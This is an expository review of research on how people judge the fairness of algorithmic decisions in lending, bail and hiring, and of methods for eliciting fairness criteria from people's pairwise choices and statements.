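Each of these studies offered participants a different set of options, and that alone can change which criterion is most popular. Harrison and colleagues left out equalized odds because it is hard to explain briefly, and the cancer-detection survey offered only options about accuracy.

| Study | Question asked | Information shown | Sample | Favoured criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
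| Srivastava and colleagues | Which algorithm is more discriminatory? | Ten people, their true outcomes and two sets of predictions | 100 per scenario | Demographic parity |
| Saxena and colleagues | How fair is each division of a loan? | Two applicants' repayment rates, later also race | 200 and 1,800 | Division in proportion to repayment rates |
| Harrison and colleagues | Which bail model is preferable? | Bar charts of two properties by race | 502 | Equal wrongful denials over equal accuracy; otherwise mostly divided |
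| Cheng and colleagues | Must a fair algorithm meet this criterion? | Explanations and diagrams | 12 | Equalized odds |
| Sarkar and Liem | How fair is this way of selecting candidates? | Drawings of applicants and an earlier committee's choices | 17 hiring and diversity professionals | No clear favourite; most criticised demographic parity and equal opportunity |
| Telukunta and colleagues | How fair is this kidney tool? | Patient details, predictions and surgeons' decisions | 75 | Equal accuracy, inferred by a model |
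| Sasaki and colleagues | Which rule suits this story best? | Explanations with numerical examples | 1,533 of 4,000 after a comprehension test | Equalized odds in China, equal numbers in France, equal opportunity in Japan and the US |
| *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* | How fair is each level of accuracy? | Accuracy by race and amount of training data | 85, many technically trained | Equal accuracy, until people learned that the groups differed |

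## What fairness judgements respond to that outcome statistics leave out

All of these studies asked people about rates or shares. Suppose the lender from the loan example switches to a model that approves the same people but uses applicants' relatives' debts instead of their own. Every count stays the same, so the lender passes and fails the same group criteria, yet many applicants would now call it unfair. They might be applying a principle that somebody could add to a formula, or one that no formula can express. They might also be biased, in which case a developer has reason to ignore their judgement.

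### The information behind a decision

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* reports a 2017 survey of 576 Americans by Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues. The researchers told respondents that judges in Broward County use a computer program to help decide who gets bail. Respondents then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that it was fair for the program to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire. The table gives the answers of the 196 people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and leaves out neutral answers. The other 380, who were more representative of the country, ranked the ten similarly but agreed less with each other.

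| Information | Example question | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | Is the charge a misdemeanour or a felony? | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | How often have you violated parole? | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | Did you use hard drugs as a juvenile? | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | How often do you have trouble paying bills? | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | Can you "sweet talk" people? | 46% | 44% |
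| Attitudes to crime | May a hungry person steal? | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | Is there much crime where you live? | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | How many of your friends have ever been arrested? | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | Do you often feel left out? | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | What were your usual grades? | 21% | 71% |

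A majority called half of the ten unfair, although none of them is race or sex and American discrimination law doesn't restrict their use.

To find out why, the researchers also had respondents rate each kind of information on eight properties: how reliable, relevant and private it is, whether people can change it by choice, whether it can lead someone to breach bail, whether using it can cause a vicious cycle, whether using it can harm legally protected groups, and whether membership of such a group can cause it. A statistical model using only a respondent's eight ratings predicted her verdict correctly 88% of the time. Always guessing "fair" would have been right 57% of the time, and guessing the majority's verdict on each kind of information, 72%.

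Relevance mattered far more than any other property. One extra point for relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47, while the next strongest property, whether the information can lead to a breach of bail, multiplied them by 1.29. The two properties that concern protected groups had no reliable effect.

Because one model worked for most respondents, Grgić-Hlača and her co-authors think people weigh the properties in much the same way and disagree mainly about the facts, especially about what causes what. That would make it easier to agree on a rule, but whether information is "relevant for making this decision" is hardly a purely factual question. Someone who dislikes the use of a brother's arrest record may call it irrelevant for that reason. In a separate survey that never mentioned fairness, people rated the properties much as before. Asking about fairness therefore did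 not distort the ratings on average, but respondents may still not separate relevance from fairness.

In a companion paper, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turned answers like these into a measure of process fairness. Let $U$ be the people surveyed and $U_s$ those who consider information $s$ fair to use. A model that uses a set of information $F$ then scores

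$$\frac{\left|\bigcap_{s \in F} U_s\right|}{|U|}$$

which is the share of people who accept everything the model uses. In the bail survey, 95% accepted current charges and 94% accepted the defendant's own record, so at least 89% accepted both, and a model with only these two inputs would score 89% or more. If a developer adds the criminal history of family and friends, the score can't exceed 26%, however little the model relies on it. Two variants of the measure ask whether people would accept the information if it made predictions more accurate, and whether they would accept it even if it made outcomes more unequal. On two real datasets, the researchers could achieve process fairness at little cost to fairness in outcomes, but they always lost some accuracy.

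A formula can therefore account for people's objections to particular information, if a survey measures those objections first. But it treats each kind of information separately, so it can't account for objections to a combination, and a model that isn't given a defendant's neighbourhood may still infer much about it from his job and income.

*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) presents a metric that doesn't require a survey. It uses feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, to compare how a model treats different groups. In tests on eight real datasets, this method identified the inputs behind the unfair treatment, and the corrections reduced performance only slightly. But a model that penalised everyone equally for their friends' arrests would score well on this metric, and two thirds of the bail respondents would still object to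 it.

### Being judged by a percentage

Some people object to being scored at all, whatever information the score uses. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three studies using stories in which an automated system makes a decision that is bad for someone. The system refuses a loan or a promotion, sets a car insurance premium, picks a passenger to lose a seat on an overbooked flight, or freezes a bank account. Participants read an explanation of the decision in one of four styles, such as a list of factors with the influence of each, or statistics about people in the same demographic categories.

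Participants complained that decisions were arbitrary, generalised from other people and treated people without dignity. The style of explanation affected their judgements of justice mainly when the same person saw several styles. When a participant saw only one, the scenario mattered more than the style. A refused applicant normally gets one explanation, so a lender shouldn't expect a better style of explanation to reduce these complaints much.

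Newman, Fast and Harmon reported in 2020 that people consider a personnel algorithm less fair than a manager who makes the same decision, because they think the algorithm ignores qualitative information and context. They found this in four laboratory experiments with 798 people and in a field experiment with 1,654. This complaint is partly a belief about accuracy, which evidence could confirm or refute. An applicant can feel indignity, however, even if the score is as accurate as possible.

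A lender can still answer much of the complaint with written conditions that every refused applicant must receive reasons, be allowed to add information that the form didn't ask for, and be able to appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. Anyone could check whether these conditions are met, though none of them is a rate to equalise across groups. Cost is an obstacle more often than mathematics is. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, observes that developers resist such protections because they require staff, and saving on staff is a major reason to automate. In the Netherlands, the authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal led the cabinet to resign. Narayanan attributes such cases to flawed data and the lack of any appeal, neither of which a comparison of error rates would reveal.

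### Liability on bare statistics

People can also accept a percentage as correct and still refuse to act on it. In experiments that Wells published in 1992, students and trial judges read about a bus that ran over a woman's dog. In one version, 80% of the buses on that road belong to the Blue Bus company and the rest to a competitor. In another, a witness who is right 80% of the time says the bus was blue. Participants in both versions thought there was about an 80% chance that a blue bus was responsible, but far fewer held the company liable based on its share of the buses than based on the witness's testimony.

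The two versions do differ mathematically. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{blue})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{grey})}$$

With the traffic figures, the odds start at 4 to 1 and there is no further evidence. With the witness, if both companies run the same number of buses, the odds start at 1 to 1 and the testimony raises them to 4 to 1. A rule based only on the final probability would treat the two cases the same, but a rule that also required strong evidence about the accident itself could distinguish them.

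That rule doesn't match people's verdicts either. In another version, tyre tracks from the scene matched 80% of the Blue company's buses and 20% of the competitor's. This evidence also multiplies the odds by 4, but people were still reluctant to find the company liable. Wells concluded that they want evidence whose truth depends on what happened. If a grey bus killed the dog, the witness was wrong, but the traffic figures and the match between tracks and tyres are still correct.

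A calibrated risk score resembles the traffic figures in this respect. If a defendant with an 80% risk of reoffending never reoffends, that doesn't show the score was wrong, because a fifth of the people with that score do not reoffend, so nothing he does can refute it. Liability involves blame for a past act, so people may be less reluctant to rely on statistics when deciding on a loan. But if they are reluctant there too, that would explain why an accurate percentage can still seem insulting.

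There are two good grounds for this reluctance that the probability for a single case leaves out. If the Blue company were always held liable, it would pay for all of 100 such accidents, including the 20 its competitor caused, and the competitor would have no financial reason to drive carefully. One could still call the reluctance an error, because always holding the Blue company liable would be wrong 20 times, while never doing so would leave 80 owners without the compensation they are due.

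### Who decides and who gains

Some influences on people's verdicts have a much weaker claim to a place in any criterion. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 people the same ten loan applicants, each with a forecast of repayment and then the true outcome. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the forecasts, and others that a statistical model had. Eight applicants repaid. The forecasts were wrong about four of them, in one of two patterns:

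| | Men who repaid: forecast correct | Women who repaid: forecast correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Biased | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Participants rated the model about a third of a standard deviation less fair than the analyst for identical forecasts. They were also about half a standard deviation less willing to let a bank use it. The two had similar ratings until the first wrong forecast. After that, the model's ratings fell further than the analyst's, but the difference was reliable only when the mistakes affected only women.

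By the end, participants rated the biased analyst about as highly as the unbiased model. Each of the four conditions had only around 45 people, so this comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. Yet two people who had watched the analyst wrongly predict that every woman who repaid would fail to repay still wrote that the analyst was fair.

Equal opportunity distinguishes between the two rows of the table. No outcome criterion depends on whether an analyst or a model made the decision, and it is hard to see why one should. An applicant may have good reasons to prefer an analyst, whom she can question and hold to account, but nobody in this experiment could question the analyst. If people want accountability, a rule can require it directly of any lender, whether or not the lender uses a model.

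Personal gain is an even worse candidate. Wang, Harper and Zhu reported in 2020 that people consider an algorithm fairer when it decides in their favour. This effect was larger than that of describing the algorithm as very biased against particular groups. Researchers can model self-interest, as Cappelen and his co-authors did by giving money and fairness separate weights, but they do so to remove its influence. A survey of a lender's customers should therefore record who got a loan. However, as Binns and colleagues note, research on human decisions has found that people can lose out and still think the decision just.

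### Beliefs about existing injustice

A gap that favours men violates demographic parity as much as a gap of the same size that favours women. Many people judge these gaps differently because they consider which group has suffered discrimination in the past. In *Laypeople’s Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, 1,193 Americans read about algorithms for hiring or bail. Given similar candidates or defendants, an affirmative algorithm favoured members of historically marginalised groups, a discriminatory one favoured historically privileged groups, and a fair one ignored group membership.

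Participants agreed more than the political dispute over affirmative action might suggest. By the standard measure of effect size, the type of algorithm accounted for 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail. Political differences in how people responded to the types accounted for only 2% in hiring and had no reliable effect in bail. In hiring, liberals showed a trend towards favouring affirmative algorithms in their ratings of trust and support, but the researchers don't report one for fairness. In bail, participants who were not white rated affirmative algorithms as fairer than white participants did.

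The researchers attribute these disagreements to different beliefs about who is marginalised. When asked to name marginalised groups, 82% of participants mentioned racial minorities, but only 23% mentioned women or men and 16% people on low incomes. Liberals were more likely to name most of these groups, and in the bail study white participants were less likely to name racial minorities. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since politics could shape both the beliefs and the ratings. Some participants also read two paragraphs saying that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust, but this made no difference to their ratings. Either beliefs about injustice matter less than the researchers think, or two paragraphs are too little to change those beliefs.

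A lender could easily formalise an affirmative policy by adding a bonus $w$ to the score of every applicant from group B. Someone who thinks that B has suffered no injustice will set $w = 0$, which turns the affirmative algorithm into the fair one. The disagreement is then entirely about the size of $w$, which mathematics can't settle. Narayanan gives the example of Amazon, which in 2016 chose the areas for free same-day delivery based on cost. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in one of those areas. He thinks that some definition of fairness could support almost any answer about how much of that gap Amazon should close, and that the choice should be made through democratic politics.

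### What gets lost when fairness becomes a formula

Critics of the formal criteria often combine three claims that need different support. The weakest is that existing criteria omit things that matter, and the objections to using family history and to the lack of a right of appeal are enough to establish this. A stronger claim is that no single criterion fits every context. The strongest is that no formula could be enough, however elaborate.

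Dolata and colleagues use the term "translation assumption" for the belief that fairness can be translated into mathematics without loss. One paper they quote to illustrate it notes that under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that affects groups unequally is illegal only if the decision-maker can't justify it. The paper then translates the doctrine into a requirement that protected groups have roughly equal representation in every cluster that an algorithm forms, which leaves out the decision-maker's chance to justify a difference.

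The "distributiveness assumption" is the belief that every problem of fairness concerns a distribution. A system that can't recognise the faces of some people of colour offends their dignity, but an engineer may restate this problem as an uneven distribution of recognised faces. Equal failure rates would solve the restated problem even if the system continued to humiliate people of every colour.

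In another of their examples, a person might apply twice with exactly the same record and get different answers, because other people's behaviour changed in between and the developers retrained the model. No comparison between groups detects this, but the omission is easier to fix, because a developer could write a one-line condition requiring the model to give the same answer to the same record on both dates. The example therefore supports the claim that present criteria omit things, but not the claim that any formula must do so.

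Groups can also appear to be treated equally because the records are wrong. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, point to American lenders who marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters, and to models later trained on such records. Suppose 20 people in group B would repay, but the records wrongly mark ten of them as bad borrowers. The model approves eight of the other ten and two of the mislabelled ones. An auditor who trusts the records finds a true positive rate of 80%, the same as in group A, and reports that equal opportunity holds. The model actually approved ten of B's 20 good borrowers, or 50%.

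### Context and the wider system

Selbst and four co-authors argued in 2019 that fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable, and that mathematics can't resolve disputes about it. They also warned against the "framing trap", a "failure to model the entire system" in which somebody has to enforce fairness (quoted in Cooper and Abrams).

European discrimination law is an example of how judgements of fairness depend on context. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in 2021 that it embodies "contextual equality". Courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage has to be and whether the defendant can justify it, and there is no general threshold like the four-fifths rule. Developers therefore have no fixed legal test to build into a model.

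They nevertheless proposed a statistic, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the approvals. In the loan example, group B accounts for 68 of the 118 refusals (58%) and 32 of the 82 approvals (39%). "Conditional" means repeating the comparison among applicants who are alike in some respect, such as income. If the gap disappears within each income band, the lender will say that income explains it, and the applicants may reply that discrimination explains their incomes. The statistic gives both sides a definite figure to argue about, and the judge still decides the case. So although theirs is a leading argument against automating fairness, they see a use for a formula and object mainly to applying one threshold to every case.

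Narayanan thinks that asking whether an algorithm is fair is close to a category error, because fairness belongs to the whole system of decisions. He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, one could still object to jailing people for crimes they haven't committed, or to a score that defendants can't understand or challenge. He also cites a test of a video interview tool for hiring, which gave the same candidate a much higher score after somebody digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that raised men's and women's scores equally for a bookshelf could pass an audit for bias, even though judging candidates this way is insulting to everyone who is rejected.

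Green, who with Hu objected to treating a conflict between statistics as an impossibility of fairness, uses a distinction from philosophy and law. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard when the decision is made, while substantive equality also takes account of the social hierarchies surrounding the decision. A college that admits students strictly by grades meets the formal standard but passes on any inequality between the students' schools. Green recommends reducing both the inequalities before a decision and the harm that follows an unfavourable one. In the lending example, better debt advice in the area might help more people in group B repay, or the lender could offer refused applicants a smaller loan.

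These reforms offer a way round the conflict between criteria, because the conflict arises only when base rates differ and matters less when a refusal does less damage. But they take years, and the lender has to decide about this week's applicants. Green also doesn't want substantive equality turned into another mathematical model. Yet checking whether the reforms work will still mean measuring outcomes, including whether gaps in repayment have narrowed and whether refusals harm fewer people.

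### The case for formulas

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued in 2018 that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A loan officer may hide her reasons or not know them. But if a lender has to keep its model and data, an investigator can rerun the model with the applicant's sex changed, or check how the results change when the model predicts a different outcome. The experiment by Mok and colleagues provides unintended support for this argument. Some participants who watched a biased analyst saw nothing wrong, but counting the correct forecasts by sex would have shown four out of four for men and none out of four for women.

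Formulas also help people find conflicts between their own opinions. Someone may want approved applicants from both groups to be equally likely to repay. She may also want borrowers who would repay to have the same chance of approval in both groups, and likewise those who would default. She needs arithmetic to see that she usually can't have both. Narayanan criticises fairness metrics but makes a similar case for quantifying more. He cites Stevenson and Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk assessment identifies anyone dangerous enough to justify it. Comparing error rates by race would not show whether detaining anyone is justified.

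People's perceptions make a poor final standard. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, propose that a fair system must both pass formal tests and seem fair to the people subject to its decisions. They are right that formal tests reveal little about respectful treatment, adequate explanation or the right to contest a decision. But if a system must seem fair, it can fail because applicants dislike machines or because they were rejected. It can also seem fair for bad reasons. Binns and colleagues worry about explanations that exploit people's cognitive biases to make a decision seem more just. Lindermayr and her colleagues partly meet this objection, since they want people's judgements to be informed and well calibrated, but somebody then has to decide which judgements meet that standard.

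Hedden argued in 2021 that most of the statistical criteria aren't necessary for fairness. He imagines people who each hold a coin with a known bias, sorted into two rooms, and an algorithm that predicts heads whenever a coin's chance of landing heads exceeds 50%. Suppose the coins in rooms C and D have the same chances of landing heads as the applicants in groups C and D had of repaying in the infra-marginality example. The algorithm then correctly predicts 90% of the heads in room C and 60% in room D, and its precision differs by the same amount. Yet nobody could make better predictions, and the people in room D haven't been treated badly. With other mixtures of coins, demographic parity fails too. Hedden finds that, of the criteria he considers, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

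The coin example can show only so much about loans, because coins have no history, whereas a lender that collected too little information may be to blame for the gap. Hedden's argument is compatible with this, since it shows that unequal error rates aren't unfair in themselves, although they may still be good evidence of unfairness. Narayanan reaches the same practical view for different reasons. He regards all the metrics as diagnostics that can help detect discrimination, and says that nobody should treat them as constraints. If that is right, much of the mismatch between criteria and judgements is harmless, because a diagnostic can be useful even when it omits most of what matters.

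### Whether any formula could suffice

Given enough inputs, some formula will reproduce any consistent set of past verdicts, so the claim that no formula could ever suffice is false on one reading. Eight ratings were enough to predict 88% of the verdicts on bail. A rule could even account for the reluctance to rely on bare statistics by requiring a certain kind of evidence.

A more plausible reading is that rules written in advance will mishandle some cases that nobody foresaw. Narayanan describes a Facebook moderator who came across a photograph of a Black child in a white family, captioned "a home is not a home without a pet". The company banned dehumanising speech, but its detailed rules did not cover an insult that arose only from the combination of picture and words, and the moderator could not persuade her manager to remove it. Narayanan also draws on a 1959 paper by the political scientist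 Charles Lindblom, who held that officials can't rank their values in the abstract and discover what they prefer only by choosing between actual policies. If he is right, any formula written in advance will sometimes give a result that the people who wrote it reject when they see it. Statutes have the same weakness, which legislators deal with by amending them.

Fairness may consist partly in contestability, which is people's ability to dispute the standard that others apply to them. If so, a formula that nobody may challenge is unfair whatever it contains. A lender can keep its formula and still let applicants challenge it, by publishing the criterion, hearing their objections and revising the criterion when they have a good case.

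## Turning people's judgements into a criterion

Elicitation means inferring a fairness criterion, or a measure of similarity, from a person's answers to a series of questions. The adaptive test by Srivastava and colleagues could only match people to existing criteria. Elicitation methods estimate weights, so they can produce a criterion that nobody has named. They also provide a practical check on whether a formula can capture someone's judgements. If it can, a manageable number of answers should be enough to fit the formula, which should then predict the person's answers to new questions.

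### Finding a weight by comparing models

Few people could say how many times worse it is to refuse a good borrower than to approve a bad one, but many could say which of two models they prefer. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) proposed a way to get from such preferences to a number. Suppose a person values a model at

$$a \times TN + (1-a) \times TP$$

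where $TN$ is the share of all applicants who are bad borrowers and get refused, $TP$ is the share who are good borrowers and get approved, and $a$ is her unknown weight. Approving an applicant who has a probability $p$ of repaying is worth $(1-a)p$ to her on average, and refusing him is worth $a(1-p)$. Approval is worth more whenever $p$ is above $a$, so her weight is also her ideal cut-off. Someone who thinks that refusing a bad borrower matters four times as much as approving a good one has $a = 0.8$ and wants to approve only applicants who score above 80%. To find her weight, a program can therefore show her the results of two cut-offs at a time and halve the remaining range after every four answers.

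Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ran the first test of this with people. Ten graduates compared versions of a tool for diagnosing breast cancer, using flow charts and bar charts adapted from those of Shen and colleagues. The elicited weights implied that a missed cancer was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the person. When asked directly, none of the ten could give such a figure with full confidence. In 15 further comparisons, the fitted formula matched at least 87% of the choices for nine participants and 73% for the tenth. Ali and colleagues did not compare the formula with a simpler rule, such as always choosing the version that misses fewer cancers. Such a rule might have done about as well, because all ten participants thought a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm.

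### Adding the gap between groups

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the method to fairness. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, they assume that a person prefers the model with the lower cost

$$(1-\lambda)(a_1 r_1 + a_2 r_2) + \lambda\left(b_1|r_1^A - r_1^B| + b_2|r_2^A - r_2^B|\right)$$

Here $r_1$ is the share of good borrowers refused and $r_2$ is the share of bad borrowers approved, each measured overall or within group A or B. The weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ apply to these mistakes, $b_1$ and $b_2$ apply to gaps between the groups, and $\lambda$ sets how much the gaps matter compared with the mistakes.

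To see how the search works in a simplified case, suppose that both groups have the same number of good borrowers and that an applicant cares only about how often a lender refuses good borrowers. Dividing the cost by $1-\lambda$ gives the average refusal rate plus $w$ times the gap between the groups' refusal rates, where $w = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$. Assume that $w$ is between 0 and 1. In each question, the applicant compares a model that refuses 20% of good borrowers in each group with an unequal model whose gap is 16 percentage points.

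| Question | Unequal model refuses, A and B | Average | Her choice | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% and 20% | 12% | unequal | $w$ is below 0.5 |
| 2 | 8% and 24% | 16% | equal | $w$ is above 0.25 |
| 3 | 6% and 22% | 14% | unequal | $w$ is below 0.375 |
| 4 | 7% and 23% | 15% | unequal | $w$ is below 0.3125 |

After four answers, $w$ must be between 0.25 and 0.3125, so she would accept roughly 0.3 points more wrongful refusals on average to close the gap by one point.

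A wrong answer early in the search can cause a larger error than a late one. Suppose her true weight is 0.3. In question 4, the unequal model has a cost of 19.8 and the equal one 20, so she could easily choose the wrong one. If she does but answers the later questions correctly, the search will end just above 0.3125, close to her true weight. In question 1, the costs are 16.8 and 20. A careless answer there restricts the search to weights above 0.5, and later answers can't correct the mistake.

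Hiranandani and colleagues assume that a person makes mistakes only when two models are nearly equally good by that person's own criterion. Under that assumption, they prove that the estimated weights will be close to the true ones, and that the number of questions needed grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

The full method has three stages, which keep the weights from being confused with each other. The first finds the weights on mistakes using only models with the same error rates in both groups, so there is no gap to object to. The second finds the weights on gaps using models that approve everyone in one group, then models that refuse everyone in that group. The direction of each gap is then known, so the formula is a simple weighted sum. The third finds $\lambda$ using models that decide by coin toss for one group and do no better than a coin toss for the other.

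These questions make the mathematics easy but are strange to ask an applicant. Someone asked about a lender that refuses everyone in group B may be too appalled to weigh the error rates in group A. The paper's simulated participants did not have this difficulty because each was a formula with randomly chosen weights. The method recovered those weights closely, but it needed several hundred answers each time, even with only two groups and two outcomes.

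The assumed formula also excludes some common objections. Its gap terms compare only error rates, so it does not fit a person who wants demographic parity or predictive parity. It also treats a gap the same in either direction, so it does not fit someone who minds a gap more when it hurts the group with a history of discrimination. The method would still return weights for these people, and only further test questions like those of Ali and colleagues could show that the weights were wrong. Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledge that their method also has the general limits of group criteria.

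### Learning from statements about two people

People who find error rates confusing may still have a firm opinion about how two particular applicants should be treated relative to each other. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) proposes building a model from such opinions. For each pair, a person can say that both applicants must get the same treatment, that one particular applicant must do at least as well as the other, or that there is no constraint. Unlike the individual fairness of Dwork and her co-authors, this method doesn't require anyone to quantify how similar two people are.

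The algorithm takes these statements and a set of past cases with their outcomes, and looks for the most accurate model that respects the statements closely enough. The developer defines "closely enough" by setting two tolerances. The first, $\gamma$, is the largest difference in probability that doesn't count as a violation. Suppose $\gamma$ is 10 percentage points, a model approves Dev with a probability of 80% and Carla with a probability of 50%, and half of the people consulted say that Carla should do at least as well as Dev. The difference of 30 points exceeds $\gamma$ by 20 points, but this excess counts as 10 because only half of the people made the statement. The second tolerance, $\eta$, limits the average of these weighted excesses over all the pairs.

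In each round of training, the algorithm raises the penalty on every statement that the current model violates, then retrains the model to minimise mistakes and penalties together. This raises the penalty for approving Dev and lowers it for approving Carla. The final model is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds.

Jung and colleagues prove that the result is nearly as accurate as the best model of the chosen type that meets the tolerances, provided that each retraining step finds the best model for its penalties. With enough cases and pairs, violations will also be about as rare among new applicants. The guarantee covers only what people said, even if they spoke carelessly or without knowing the facts. If Carla and Dev look alike on paper but Dev's debts come from a one-off medical bill that the form doesn't mention, a demand to treat them equally will still bind the lender.

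Statements that two people should get equal predictions can never contradict each other outright, because a model that gives everyone the same chance satisfies all of them. Conflicting statements instead make the model less accurate, and Jung and colleagues measured this loss in a study of 43 undergraduates. Each participant saw 50 random pairs of defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data and said which pairs should get equal predictions. They were shown each defendant's sex, age, race, criminal record and current charge, but not whether the defendant had reoffended.

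Without any constraints, the best model was wrong about 32% of the defendants. For some students, the algorithm could greatly reduce violations with little loss of accuracy, but for others it could do no better than replace some of the model's predictions with coin tosses. The number of statements a student made explained part of this variation, but even among students who made about 16 statements each, error rates differed by nearly eight percentage points at the same tolerance.

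The students made 1,432 such statements, and the most accurate model violated only about a quarter of them. A developer who allows a minority of statements to be violated can therefore keep all of the accuracy, but the violated statements will be those that would reduce accuracy most if enforced, regardless of how much people care about them. The gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants also tended to be smaller when the statements were enforced more strictly. Part of that effect may be automatic, because coin tosses produce equal error rates in every group. The students were not defendants, and Jung and colleagues warn against using the students' answers to change COMPAS.

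### Whether people give the same answer twice

Both methods treat an answer as evidence of a lasting preference. To test this, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people in ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed answers from 52 people.

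When nearly all participants agreed about a pair of patients, individuals repeated their usual choice more than 99% of the time. On three pairs that divided the participants, individuals repeated their usual choice only 86% to 88% of the time. In one of these pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and was underweight, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and was obese. Participants split 53% to 47% on this pair, and individuals departed from their usual choice about one time in seven. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

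On that pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it, so haste doesn't explain the departures. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature of a patient, and used the weights to score both patients. People changed their answers more often when the two scores were close, with a correlation of 0.43 between the difference in scores and stability. This supports the assumption of Hiranandani and colleagues that people make mistakes mainly on close calls. In a search like the one in the loan example, most of the questions end up being close calls, but mistakes on them do little harm as long as the person's weight stays the same.

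The weights may not stay the same, however. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed 80% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of model, while models of two different people agreed 73% to 78% of the time. Imprecise fitting explains only part of the disagreement between one person's sessions. Sixty answers are too few to fit a model precisely, but when the researchers replaced each person's answers with those of a perfectly consistent rule, the models agreed about 89% of the time. A lender that elicits a criterion from an applicant may therefore get a noticeably different one from her a week later.

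*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) suggests sampling people's choices repeatedly over time, so that the result reflects deeply held views more than passing ones. This should reduce the effect of moods, but it helps less when someone is torn, because a 55% preference for one patient is an average of her answers and may not be a view she would defend. Judgements about fairness criteria could well be less stable than judgements about patients, because comparing two lenders' error rates is a less familiar task.

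### Explaining the criteria and letting people negotiate

Researchers can also explain the criteria and let people pick one, rather than infer a criterion from their choices. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step procedure for this: explain, ask, review and negotiate. In an hour alone with a researcher, each participant explores eight criteria on a screen that shows how individual applicants fare under them, then names three favourites and says how much unfairness is tolerable. Participants later meet in small teams to review the criteria and try to agree on one.

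Eighteen people without a background in AI tried it on a credit model. Seven of them put conditional statistical parity first. It requires equal approval rates among applicants who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as employment. Six chose counterfactual fairness, which the researchers measured by changing an applicant's sex, age or status as a foreign worker and checking whether the decision stayed the same. Five chose consistency, which compares an applicant's result with those of the five most similar applicants. Two of these people put counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first. Nobody put demographic parity first, which strengthens the suspicion that Srivastava's participants favoured it partly because it was easy to see.

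The researchers deliberately put people with different preferences in the same team and told them that everyone had to approve any result. One team voted, discarding the less popular criteria until it was split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. In another, members took turns defending their first choices, and nobody changed their mind. In the third, two people did most of the arguing.

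All three teams combined criteria. Two agreed to apply conditional statistical parity first and use individual criteria as a backup, which in one team meant a second look at anyone who complained. The third put counterfactual fairness first.

These agreements leave open what to do when the combined criteria conflict. Suppose that among skilled workers, women have shorter credit histories and therefore lower scores. To approve equal shares of skilled men and women, the lender must set a lower cut-off for women. Some men just below the men's cut-off would then get a loan if the form said they were women, which violates counterfactual fairness. Whoever builds the model must choose which criterion to relax. The teams' order of priority only partly settles this, because it doesn't specify how large a violation of one criterion is acceptable to avoid a small violation of the other.

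### Participants who set up the whole test

A later study gave people more of the decisions that developers usually make. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked participants which characteristics of a loan applicant to protect, which criterion to use for each, and how much deviation to allow. Participants could also invent their own criteria. The analysis covered 26 people with no training in AI, who each spent nearly two hours on the task.

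The credit data contained 20 characteristics, and developers who use it typically test for fairness on three of them: sex, age and foreign worker status. Participants selected six on average, and every characteristic except the size of the loan was selected by at least one participant.

| Characteristic | Participants who selected it |
|---|---|
| Sex | 21 |
| Foreign worker | 21 |
| Age | 20 |
| Telephone | 15 |
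| Dependants | 12 |
| Purpose of the loan | 10 |

No discrimination law protects people without a telephone, but participants objected to the use of information about telephone ownership because it seemed irrelevant to repayment, much as the bail respondents had objected to information about free time.

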